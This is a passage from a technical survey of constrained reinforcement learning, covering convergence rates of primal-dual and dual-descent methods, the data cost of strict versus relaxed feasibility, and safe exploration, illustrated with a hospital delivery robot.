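$$\Phi = \mathrm{KL}(p_\tau \,\|\, p) + \tfrac12(\lambda - \lambda_\tau)^2 .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two policies are the same. As τ approaches zero, Φ becomes half the distance $D$ used earlier to explain the cycling.

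Let $x = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ be the logarithm of the odds of acting fast. With step size η, and to first order in η, the policy update changes Φ by

$$-\eta\,(p - p_\tau)(\lambda - \lambda_\tau) \;-\; \eta\tau\,(p - p_\tau)(x - x_\tau),$$

and the price update changes it by

$$+\eta\,(p - p_\tau)(\lambda - \lambda_\tau) \;-\; \eta\tau\,(\lambda - \lambda_\tau)^2 .$$

The leading terms cancel, as they did without damping, but now the two terms containing τ remain, and together they reduce Φ by at least ητΦ. Allowing an error of $C\eta^2$ for the finite size of the steps gives

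$$\Phi_{k+1} \le (1 - \eta\tau)\,\Phi_k + C\eta^2 .$$

The distance therefore shrinks by a constant factor in each episode until it reaches a floor of about $C\eta/\tau$. The step size must be small compared with the damping, or the outward drift from finite steps exceeds the damping. In the toy problem, this happens when $\eta$ exceeds about $8\tau$.

Weaker damping leaves a smaller bias, but the swings fade more slowly. With small steps, each swing near the solution is a little over a quarter the size of the one before when τ = 0.1, and about 88 per cent of the size when τ = 0.01. At a step size of 0.01, shrinking a small swing to a hundredth of its size takes about 4,700 episodes with τ = 0.1 and 53,000 with τ = 0.01.

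### Reducing the bias

Tran and colleagues use this argument to bound the final policy's error. The policy's cost and reward differ from those of the damped solution by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\Phi}$, and the damped solution has an error proportional to τ. For a total error of order ε, τ must therefore be of order ε and Φ of order $\varepsilon^2$. Keeping the floor $\eta/\tau$ that low requires a step size η of order $\varepsilon^3$. Since Φ shrinks at rate ητ, the number of updates is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

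Müller and colleagues had proved a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-10}$ for a known environment. Much of the difference comes from the cap on the multiplier. Below the cap, the damped solution exceeds the budget by exactly $\tau\lambda_\tau$, as in the toy problem. At the cap, the excess may be larger. Müller and colleagues did not rule this out, so their bound contains both $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\max}$. To make both terms of order $\varepsilon$, they let the cap grow like $1/\varepsilon$ and reduced the damping to order $\varepsilon^2$, which slows the algorithm.

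Tran and colleagues show that the damped price never reaches a suitably chosen fixed cap. Let ξ be the Slater gap, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $A$ the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. At the price $\lambda_\tau$, the safest policy scores at least $\xi\lambda_\tau$, and the damped policy scores at least as much. Changing the price to zero cannot lower the damped policy's score, because $\lambda_\tau$ is the price that minimises it. At a price of zero, the score consists only of reward and entropy, so it is at most $H(1 + \tau\ln A)$. Therefore

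$$\lambda_\tau \le \frac{H(1 + \tau\ln A)}{\xi} .$$

A cap of twice this size, with τ set to 1, is always high enough. In Tran and colleagues' analysis, fixing the cap this way reduces the number of updates from order $\varepsilon^{-8}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Kitamura and colleagues had already used the same bound on the Lagrange multiplier in 2024.

### When the environment is known

Planning in a known environment is much easier because the algorithm can compute each policy's reward and cost exactly. The fastest rates in Lu and colleagues' recent work come from *dual descent*, which finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier before updating the multiplier. Without entropy, the toy version flipped between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ because the best score, as a function of the multiplier, had a corner at the multiplier's right value. Entropy smooths this corner, so the excess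 over the budget and the updates to the multiplier both shrink as the multiplier approaches the right value.

Lu and colleagues first prove a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ with entropy alone. Adding the quadratic term improves it to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because errors in earlier updates to the Lagrange multiplier then fade instead of accumulating. An earlier dual method had the same rate but needed a more complicated accelerated update. All these rates count policy updates, including those in the inner loop that finds the best policy for each multiplier value. That loop needs only about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, but running it after every multiplier change is cumbersome.

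They then reduce the inner loop to a single policy update, which turns dual descent into a primal-dual method. The policy no longer converges for each new Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier must change slowly enough for the policy to track it. This version needs order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ updates. The rate improves to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ if the algorithm first solves the problem accurately at the starting multiplier, because each update roughly squares the policy's error when the policy is close to its target. An error of 0.01, for example, becomes about 0.0001. With two inner updates per multiplier change, the rate is $\varepsilon^{-2.75}$, and with three it is $\varepsilon^{-2.375}$.

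Both methods finish by computing a new policy for the final Lagrange multiplier. This step is useful only because of the entropy term, which makes the right multiplier determine a single policy. The user can therefore discard every policy from training and keep only the multiplier.

Lu and colleagues' proofs allow several constraints and assume a positive Slater gap, discounted rewards and a finite number of states. Unlike many earlier proofs, they do not require an episode to have some chance of starting in every state. A hospital robot that begins every shift at its charging point would not meet that requirement.

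*Optimistic gradients* can also stop the cycling. "Optimistic" here means that each player extrapolates the other's last move, and has nothing to do with uncertain actions. If the price has risen from 0.8 to 1, the agent updates its policy as if the price were already 1.2, so it starts to slow down before it overshoots. In the toy problem with a step size of 0.1, each small swing is about 15 per cent smaller than the last, and the agent settles at exactly $p = 1/2$ because there is no damping to bias it.

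*ReLOAD* uses this idea and proves convergence, but gives no rate. For a single constraint, Ding and colleagues' optimistic method needs a number of updates proportional only to ln(1/ε), but Lu and colleagues object that this rate depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large.

### When the agent has to explore

An agent that does not know its environment adds an estimation error to every update, and the effect on the rate depends on how the agent uses its data. If it runs one new episode per update and keeps all the earlier ones, its estimation errors add up to order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. With a step size of about $1/(\tau K)$, they contribute $1/(\tau\sqrt{K})$ to Φ. This contribution must be at most $\varepsilon^2$, and τ is of order ε, so $K$ must be of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

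If the agent instead collects a fresh batch of episodes for each policy and discards the old ones, it needs order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes per batch and order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ batches. Tran and colleagues prove both results, so in their analysis discarding old data raises the total from $\varepsilon^{-6}$ to $\varepsilon^{-10}$. The total for Müller and colleagues' algorithm is $\varepsilon^{-14}$. Tran and colleagues also credit FlexDOME, the algorithm with a shrinking safety margin, with $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so their exponent does not improve on FlexDOME's for small problems.

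Their main advance is the extension to large state spaces. They assume that a list of $d$ known numbers, called features, describes each state and action, and that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The bound then depends on $d$ instead of the number of states. Suppose the hospital robot has 10,000 positions, 100 battery levels and four actions. A method that treats each combination separately has a factor of about $6 \times 10^{19}$, the cube of four million, in its bound. With 20 features, the factor is 8,400. This result requires the features to describe the hospital exactly, and the bound includes a further error if the policy class cannot represent the updates.

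The table sets all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms. Every result in it assumes a positive Slater gap.

| Result | Environment | Updates or episodes | For ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | known | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates | 10 billion |
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | known | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ updates, with an accurate start | 3,200 |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | known | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, with an inner loop | 100 |
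| Müller and colleagues | unknown | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes | $10^{14}$ |
| Kitamura and colleagues | unknown | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ episodes | 10 million |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing data | unknown | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes | 1 million |

The rows for known and unknown environments are not comparable, because an update in a known environment is a calculation, while an episode in an unknown one may be a shift in a real hospital. The constants also matter. For a problem with five states, five actions and five steps, Tran and colleagues' formula gives about $2 \times 10^{21}$ episodes at ε = 0.1, even with a Slater gap of 1. Their guarantee covers only the final policy, whereas Müller and colleagues prove a slower bound but also limit strong regret during training.

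Tran and colleagues also ran their method with and without damping for 15,000 updates on a small problem with linear features. The undamped version swung more widely, both with fresh batches and with reused data. This supports the explanation of the swings, but the problem was small enough to solve exactly, so the test does not show how the method performs on a large one.

### Does Müller and colleagues' algorithm converge?

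Published accounts disagree on whether the algorithm of Müller and colleagues has a last-iterate convergence guarantee. Müller and colleagues remark that their proof establishes one for a learning agent, and Tran and colleagues read the proof the same way, but Kitamura and colleagues list the algorithm as having no such guarantee.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm's settings depend on the number of episodes, $K$, which the user must fix in advance. If $K$ is a million, the damping is $K^{-1/7}$, or about 0.14, and the toy agent settles at $p = 0.63$. Continuing the same run for another billion episodes would not shrink the error, because the damping stays at 0.14. A user who wants a better policy has to start a new run with a larger $K$. Across such runs, the error of the final policy tends to zero as $K$ grows, at a rate of at least $K^{-1/14}$.

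Müller and colleagues' definition refers to a single endless sequence of policies, so on a strict reading Kitamura and colleagues are right. But someone who plans to stop training after a million episodes only needs a bound on the millionth policy, and the theorem provides one. Lu and colleagues and Tran and colleagues also choose their settings for a target accuracy, so their theorems are of this kind too.

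Kitamura and colleagues' own objection is to the exploration bonus, but the logarithm of $K$ in it does harm only if $K$ keeps growing.

Their algorithm avoids both problems by using a different bonus and shrinking the damping and step size during training. In episode $k$, the distance to the damped solution shrinks by a proportion $\eta_k\tau_k$, the product of the step size and the damping. If these proportions add up to a finite total, the effect of the starting point never fully disappears, so the product must fall more slowly than $1/k$. A rate of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ would require it to fall exactly like $1/k$, which the proof does not allow, so the proven rate is $\varepsilon^{-7}$.

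This is true convergence, but the bound is very loose. One term does not depend on ε and comes to about $10^{45}$ episodes with the recommended settings. Kitamura and colleagues used other settings in their experiment. The theorem gives a rate of about $\varepsilon^{-67}$ for those settings, but the agent still converged quickly. The experiment is good evidence for shrinking the damping over time, but it hardly tests the rate.

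### Close to the budget, on the wrong side

All these theorems guarantee only an epsilon-feasible policy, which can exceed the budget by up to epsilon, and the damped solution is over the budget whenever the constraint matters. With Kitamura and colleagues' settings, the toy agent's target is 0.13 over the budget after a million episodes and 0.01 over after $10^{14}$. The target converges to a feasible policy but never reaches one, like the agent that approached the budget from outside.

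Dropping the quadratic term removes this bias. In Lu and colleagues' version of dual descent with entropy alone, the exact solution meets the budget exactly. But the algorithm finds the Lagrange multiplier only approximately, and the policy is sensitive to it. The theorem allows the resulting policy to be over or under the budget. With τ = 0.1 in the toy problem, a multiplier 1 per cent too low gives $p = 0.525$, which is over the budget, and one 1 per cent too high gives $p = 0.475$, which is under it.

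## What does it cost to return a policy with no violation at all?

A designer can keep the final policy within the budget by having the agent aim below it. This gives up some reward, and keeping that loss small takes much more data.

### Two standards

Theorists distinguish two goals for the policy $\hat\pi$ that a learner returns. *Relaxed feasibility* allows a small error in both reward and cost:

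$$V_r(\hat\pi) \ge V_r(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c(\hat\pi) \le b + \varepsilon .$$

*Strict feasibility* allows an error only in reward:

$$V_r(\hat\pi) \ge V_r(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c(\hat\pi) \le b .$$

Both standards concern only expected cost, and the policy needs to meet them only with probability $1-\delta$ over the training data. In the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent roughly triples it.

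### Why a safety margin works

Suppose the agent's estimate of every policy's cost is within $e$ of the truth. If it plans with a budget of $b - e$, the policy it chooses has an estimated cost of at most $b - e$, and therefore a true cost of at most $b$.

To find the price of this safety, let $m$ be the amount by which the designer lowers the budget, and let ζ be the Slater gap, so that the safest policy costs $b - \zeta$. Liu, Li and Yang consider a mixture that follows the safest policy with probability $m/\zeta$ and the optimal policy otherwise. Its expected cost is at most

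$$\Big(1 - \frac{m}{\zeta}\Big)\,b + \frac{m}{\zeta}\,(b - \zeta) = b - m ,$$

so it fits the lowered budget. If an episode has $H$ steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, switching to the safest policy loses at most $H$. The mixture therefore loses at most $Hm/\zeta$ in expectation, and the best policy within the lowered budget does at least as well. The argument needs $m$ to be no larger than ζ.

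For the hospital robot, lowering the budget from 0.2 to 0.19 collisions means mixing in the service corridor with probability 0.01/0.1, or one tenth. The expected reward falls from 7 to 6.9.

Estimation errors can double the loss. The agent may overestimate the cost of a good policy by $e$ and reject it, so it is certain to accept a policy only if the policy's true cost is at most $b - 2e$. The loss can then reach $2He/\zeta$, plus any error in estimating rewards.

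### How much more data

Relaxed feasibility allows cost errors of about $\varepsilon$. Strict feasibility requires errors of about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, which is smaller by a factor of $H/\zeta$. Since statistical errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, strict feasibility should require about $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data.

The bounds of Liu, Li and Yang have exactly this ratio. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

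$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes for relaxed and } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \text{ for strict feasibility.}$$

They use a fixed margin of $m = \varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. Apart from errors that more computation can remove, their bound on the cost regret after $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K} - Km$. The first term grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and the second as $K$, so the margin covers all the accumulated error once $K$ reaches $SAH^3/m^2$. Substituting for $m$ gives the strict bound.

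With 10 steps and a Slater gap of 0.5, the ratio is 400, so if 10,000 episodes were enough for relaxed feasibility, strict feasibility would take four million. For an ε of 0.1, the margin is only 0.0025 and reduces reward by at most 0.05. Most of the burden is collecting enough data for such a small margin to be sufficient.

Constants can raise the ratio further. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) proves a theorem with explicit constants. Let $f$ bound the errors in planning and in estimating cost. The relaxed policy loses at most $4f$ of reward and exceeds the budget by at most $6f$. The strict policy does not exceed the budget, but it can lose up to $16fH/\zeta$ of reward, and the theorem requires $f$ to be at most a sixth of the gap. In the same example, relaxed feasibility requires $f = \varepsilon/6$ and strict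 feasibility requires $f = \varepsilon/320$, so strict feasibility takes about 2,800 times as much data.

$\zeta/H$ is the Slater gap as a share of the largest possible cost. In the example it is 5 per cent, which gives a ratio of $1/0.05^2 = 400$. Because costs cannot be negative, the gap cannot exceed the budget. If the budget is 1 per cent of the largest possible cost, the formula gives a ratio of at least 10,000, however safe the safest policy is.

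Relaxed feasibility avoids this dependence because the designer can raise the budget instead of lowering it. Liu, Li and Yang add ε/2 to the budget, which guarantees a gap of at least ε/2 even if the original problem has none. This also limits how large the weight on cost has to be.

### A cost that no algorithm avoids

Vaswani and colleagues prove that the extra data is unavoidable in the worst case. They study infinite-horizon discounted problems, where $H$ is the effective number of steps, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and γ is the discount factor. Any algorithm that always meets the strict standard needs at least order $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples on some of these problems, and their algorithm matches this rate. For relaxed feasibility, it needs order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the same as for a problem without constraints.

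A choice between two actions illustrates the reason. The first action earns $H$ but costs $\zeta$ more than the budget, while the second earns nothing and costs $\zeta$ less. The optimal policy takes each half the time. With $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.5$, it earns 5. If the agent overestimates the second action's cost by 0.05, it takes the second action 52.6 per cent of the time to stay within the budget under its estimate. It then earns 4.74, a loss of about five times the error in cost. If the agent underestimates the cost by 0.05, it takes the second action only 47.6 per cent of the time and exceeds the budget by 0.024.

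In the full proof, one of the $SA$ state-action pairs is slightly better than the others. Its reward is only about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ higher, so a learner without a budget could ignore it. But it also leaves more of the budget unused, which lets the best feasible policy earn about $\varepsilon$ more. A strict learner must therefore test every pair accurately enough to detect a difference of $\varepsilon\zeta/H$.

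This lower bound applies to an agent with a simulator, also called a *generative model*, which can sample what happens after any action in any state. The hospital robot's designers could, for example, place a simulated robot in any corridor with any battery charge. Liu, Li and Yang point out that the bound also covers agents that must learn online from whole episodes, because a simulator can play out whole episodes too. If an online learner needed less data than the bound requires, running it inside the simulator would contradict the theorem. Their own algorithm learns online and matches the bound, so learning without a simulator needs no more data. It may be more dangerous, however, because a real robot can hurt people in collisions while it learns.

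### More constraints, more states and recorded data

Real problems often have several constraints. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the simulator result to $I$ constraints. The data requirement grows by a factor of $I$ for relaxed feasibility and $I^3$ for strict feasibility, so with five constraints it is 5 times larger for relaxed feasibility and 125 times larger for strict. The cube may come only from the proof, which has to cover every combination of Lagrange multipliers on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the bound can be improved, because an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues has a factor of only $I$, although it depends more heavily on $H$.

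For linear problems like those that Tran and colleagues study, Liu, Yang and Vaswani give a bound that depends on the number of features, $d$, instead of the number of states and actions. For the hospital with four million combinations of state and action, using 20 features reduces the factor to $d^2 = 400$. Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the bound has the right dependence on $d$, ε and ζ, and that only its power of $H$ is too high.

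Some designers can't use a simulator or run experiments and have only records of past operation. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) proves a strict guarantee for this case. The records must cover what the optimal policy does. A coefficient $C$ measures how much more often the optimal policy takes an action in a state than the records contain it, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $C$. If the optimal policy regularly had the robot use a lift that never appears in the records, $C$ would be infinite. The designer also has to supply an upper limit on $C$, and if it is too low, the returned policy may violate the constraint. A second version of the algorithm starts with a low limit and doubles it until the resulting policy passes a check and further doubling no longer improves the reward.

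The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The first row counts episodes, and the others count single transitions.

| Result | Access to the environment | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and Yang | whole episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Buckley and colleagues, $I$ constraints | simulator | $I\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $I^3SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
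| Liu, Yang and Vaswani, $d$ features | simulator | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Chen, Zhang and Wen, $I$ constraints | recorded data | – | $C\min(SA,\,S+I)\,H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

### Which policy has zero violation?

The first four algorithms in the table return a mixture policy, so "zero violation" holds only on average over the random draw of a policy from the mixture. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues stores only deterministic policies, because it adds small random amounts to the rewards to break ties between actions. In the toy problem, nearly half the policies in a near-optimal mixture would therefore have a cost of twice the budget.

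With long-run averages, even a single policy that chooses at random can have this problem. The lower-bound proof of Wei and colleagues uses an example with two routes. The safe route earns no reward and stays ζ below the budget, while the other earns more and exceeds the budget by ζ. Runs are endless, and where a route ends determines the average from then on, so any run that takes the second route exceeds the budget permanently.

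Chen, Zhang and Wen compute a single policy from averaged visit frequencies and guarantee that it has zero violation. With a simulator, a designer could also get a single policy by solving the estimated problem with linear programming. But the tight bound of Vaswani and colleagues covers only the policies that their algorithm produces. For an arbitrary planner, they mention a relaxed guarantee that needs $S$ times as much data, which is 1,000 times as much for a problem with 1,000 states.

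### A small or unknown gap

In these strict bounds, halving the Slater gap quadruples the data requirement. This can be too pessimistic for a particular problem, because $H/\zeta$ is only an upper limit on how much reward is lost per unit of margin. Suppose the hospital cuts its budget from 0.2 to 0.11 collisions. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, so the formula gives a data requirement 100 times as large. But the loss is still 10 points per collision, so a margin of 0.001 lowers reward by 0.01 points under either budget. The smaller gap matters mainly because it limits the margin. A margin of 0.02 was possible under the old budget, but no policy can meet it under the new one.

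Several of these algorithms take the gap as an input, but the designer rarely knows it. Buckley and colleagues note that any positive number below the true gap works, although guessing half the true gap quadruples the data requirement. A guess far above the true gap is more dangerous, because the designer also uses it to cap the penalty weight. In the two-action example, the right penalty weight is 10. If the cap is lower, the first action always scores higher, and the agent exceeds the budget in every episode.

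Vaswani and colleagues show how to use a simulator to estimate the gap $\zeta$ between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. The agent ignores the reward and estimates the lowest cost, first to within $H$, then to within $H/2$, $H/4$ and so on. It stops when the estimated gap is at least nine times the current accuracy. With $H = 10$ and a true gap of 0.5, it stops at an accuracy of about 0.04, with an estimated gap between 0.46 and 0.54. This takes order $SAH^3/\zeta^2$ samples. Learning a policy with no violation takes more by a factor of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

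An agent that learns online can also estimate the gap, but the known bound is worse. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives an estimate that, with high probability, is no higher than the true gap, which is safer than an overestimate. The number of episodes needed for the estimate is proportional to $1/\zeta^4$, so a gap of $\zeta = 0.1$ contributes a factor of 10,000. This number does not depend on how long training continues afterwards, so the total violation can still stay below a constant.

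### No gap at all

If the gap is zero, the safest policy uses the whole budget, so there is no room for a margin. Chen, Zhang and Wen prove that no algorithm working from recorded data can then guarantee zero violation. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected violation shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of samples.

Even with new data, an agent may be unable to tell which policy stays within budget. Suppose one of two actions costs exactly the budget of 0.5 on average and the other costs 0.505, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each try costs either 0 or 1. After 10,000 tries of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.007, which is larger than the true difference of 0.005. The agent will often choose the wrong action, and mixing the two also exceeds the budget. More data would settle this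 case, but a smaller difference would cause the same problem again.

A budget of zero always leads to this problem, since no policy can have an expected cost below zero. A hospital that allows no expected collisions cannot confirm from experience alone that a robot complies. Even 10,000 shifts without a collision are consistent with a rate of one collision in about 3,300 shifts. The designers need other knowledge, such as an action they know is harmless.

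### When no policy is feasible

A hospital can also set a budget that no robot can meet. Suppose that acting slowly in the toy problem has a cost of 0.6 instead of zero, while the budget is still 0.5. A primal-dual algorithm then raises its Lagrange multiplier after every episode until it reaches the cap. If the cap is high enough, the agent settles on acting slowly, which is the least harmful policy but still exceeds the budget. A multiplier that stays at its cap is a sign that the budget may be impossible to meet, but it does not prove this, because a cap that is too low has the same effect.

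Confidence limits on costs show more clearly whether any policy can meet the budget. If Efroni and colleagues' optimistic planner finds no policy within the budget even under the most favourable assumptions that fit the data, there is with high probability none. If some policy stays within the budget even under the least favourable assumptions that fit the data, the budget is achievable. When neither is true, the agent needs more data.

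The gap-estimation method of Vaswani and colleagues can serve the same purpose, although they designed it for feasible problems. Its stopping rule depends only on the distance between the lowest cost and the budget, so it also stops when the lowest cost is too high, and the sign of the difference then shows that no policy meets the budget. If the lowest cost equals the budget, the method will probably never stop, so a user can set a limit in advance. If it has not stopped at an accuracy of 0.01, the lowest achievable cost is within 0.1 of the budget, either above or below it.

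Relaxed feasibility can hide the fact that no policy meets the original budget. Suppose the designer raises the budget by ε/2, and even the safest policy exceeds the original budget by ε/4. The algorithm may still return a policy that is less than ε over the original budget. The user sees only a small excess and cannot tell whether more data would remove it.

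## Can every policy be safe while the agent is still learning?

A guarantee of zero violation for the returned policy puts no limit on what happens before the agent returns it. A robot that learns in a working hospital may cause hundreds of collisions on the way to a policy that causes very few. A stricter guarantee covers every policy the agent uses in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

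$$V_c(\pi_k) \le b \quad \text{for every episode } k = 1, \dots, K .$$

As before, the budget limits only the expected cost.

### Why an agent cannot start from nothing

Suppose an agent has two unfamiliar actions. One costs 1 and the other costs nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and its expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.4. Its first policy must take one of the two with probability at least 1/2. If that is the costly one, the expected cost is at least 0.5, so no first policy is feasible in both cases. The constraint is easy to meet if the agent knows the costs, since always taking the free action leaves it 0.4 below the budget. A better algorithm would not help, because the agent must choose its first policy before it has any data.

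*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, even with a single state, no algorithm without prior knowledge can be safe in every round and also have sublinear reward regret.

Knowing one safe action may not be enough either. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers an agent that may take only actions it can already show to be safe. If even perfect knowledge of those actions cannot show that any other action is safe, the agent can never try anything else. If this loses it some fixed amount of reward per round, its regret is linear. A robot under this rule would never use a new lift, even a fast and harmless one, because it learns nothing about lifts from trips along the corridor.

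### What the agent must know beforehand

The most common assumption is that the agent knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. For problems with a single state, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) assumes that the agent knows both the safest strategy and its cost, which gives it room to explore in the early rounds. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* argues that this kind of assumption is reasonable because many real systems have a "do-nothing" policy. A delivery robot can stay at its charging station, for example, but automated anaesthesia has no such option because stopping halfway through an operation is dangerous.

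A controller already in service is often a better candidate. If robots that use the service corridor have had 1,000 collisions in 10,000 shifts, their collision rate is 0.1 below the budget, with a standard error of about 0.003. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to know the policy's exact cost in advance, as do Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. But somebody has to be sure that the policy is safe where the agent will learn.

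Smoothness is a second kind of prior knowledge, and it lets evidence about one action carry over to similar ones. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) assume that a small change in the controls changes the system's behaviour only slightly, and that at least one control is known to be safe. Their method runs a safe control several times, estimates how often the system stays in the safe region, and applies that estimate to nearby controls, allowing for more error. It then tries the most uncertain control that still looks safe after this allowance, so the set of proven controls spreads outwards.

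Smoothness is plausible for a chemical process or a drone in open air, but less so near obstacles, where a shift of a centimetre can cause a collision. The designer also has to choose a value for the smoothness, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues point out that a cautious value keeps the method safe but slows exploration. Their method also has to return the system to its starting condition between runs. Drones can usually do this in training, but operators often cannot reset a batch chemical reactor once irreversible reactions begin.

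Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that an agent spreading outwards from the policies it knows to be safe cannot safely discover policies that are cut off from them. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on the left will never find the route on the right if every gradual change towards that route goes through the obstacle. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies that the agent can reach by gradual safe changes.

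Finally, the agent's error estimates must be *calibrated*, meaning that with high probability the true costs and dynamics lie within the stated range of uncertainty. With few states, this follows from counting visits, provided the environment doesn't change. For smooth systems, it follows from the designer's bound on smoothness. For neural networks, designers have to assume it. This is the least realistic of the assumptions, because it is hardest to check in states the agent has avoided as possibly dangerous.

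### Paying for exploration with unused budget

When the budget applies to expected cost, the agent can explore without assuming smoothness, because it can occasionally take an action not yet known to be safe. One algorithm in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* mixes the known safe policy with a riskier one in every episode, choosing the mixing probability so that even a pessimistic estimate of the cost stays within the budget.

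Suppose the hospital robot stops after its first collision, so that no shift can cost more than 1. Before it has ever entered the main hall, it can assume that every shift there ends in a collision and still use the hall one shift in nine:

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times 1 = 0.2 .$$

If the robot later learns from data that the hall causes at most $U$ expected collisions per shift, it can use the hall with probability $0.1/(U - 0.1)$. As $U$ falls from 1 towards the true value of 0.5, this probability rises from 1/9 to the optimal 1/4. Suppose $U$ is always two standard errors above the true value. After 10,000 shifts, the robot has used the hall about 2,270 times, compared with 2,500 for the optimal policy. It has lost about 930 points of reward, or 0.09 per shift, and has never used an infeasible policy.

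This robot has only one unfamiliar route. With many unfamiliar actions, caution alone could leave the agent repeating what it knows, so algorithms assume the worst about cost and the best about reward. The bonus for reward has to be larger than the allowance for cost. To see why, let $\zeta_0$ be the known safe policy's *slack*, its distance below the budget, and let $u$ be the amount that caution adds to the estimated cost of the optimal policy. The optimal policy then appears to cost up to $b + u$, which is too much. But a mixture fits the budget if it follows the optimal policy with probability

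$$\alpha = \frac{\zeta_0}{\zeta_0 + u}$$

and the safe policy otherwise. If an episode can earn at most $H$, the mixture earns at most $(1-\alpha)H = Hu/(\zeta_0+u)$ less than the optimal policy. Now let the agent add a bonus of $Hu/\zeta_0$ to the estimated reward of the optimal policy. The mixture receives a share $\alpha$ of this bonus, which is exactly $Hu/(\zeta_0+u)$, so its estimated reward is at least the true optimum.

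The policy the agent chooses must look at least as good as this mixture. If it earns less, the difference comes from uncertainty about its actions, and trying them reduces that uncertainty. Liu, Zhou and colleagues use this argument, as do Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues. The bonus in this argument is $H/\zeta_0$ times the cost allowance, which is why safe algorithms lose more reward when the slack is small.

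### Small problems and linear ones

Liu, Zhou and colleagues apply the principle in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. After $N$ tries of an action in a state, the algorithm allows for an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. It multiplies this error by $1 + HS$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of states, and adds the result to the estimated cost to cover errors in the costs and transition probabilities. The bonus for reward is larger than this addition by a factor of $1 + 4H/\zeta_0$.

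Before each episode, the agent calculates the known safe policy's cost using these inflated costs. If this estimate is above the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget (0.15 for the corridor), the agent runs the safe policy again. Such cautious estimates can at first rule out every policy, even the safe one. Once the estimate is below the midpoint, the agent uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost fits the budget.

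The bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training. For $A$ actions and a slack of at most 1, the bound is of order $H^4S^3A/\zeta_0^2$. With five states, five actions, five steps and a slack of 1, this is about 390,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*DOPE* (2021) refines this method. OptPess-LP plans with the average transition probabilities it has observed, while the planner in *DOPE* may choose the most favourable probabilities that fit the data. The plan remains safe because the inflated costs allow for errors in those probabilities. *DOPE* also starts by running the known safe policy for a number of episodes fixed in advance.

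Both methods become impractical when there are many states, so Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues study linear problems like those of Tran and colleagues. An earlier algorithm for these problems needed computing time of order $K^H$, which is $10^{60}$ for $K = 1{,}000$ episodes of $H = 20$ steps, and it still violated the constraint during learning. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, keeps every policy feasible, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states.

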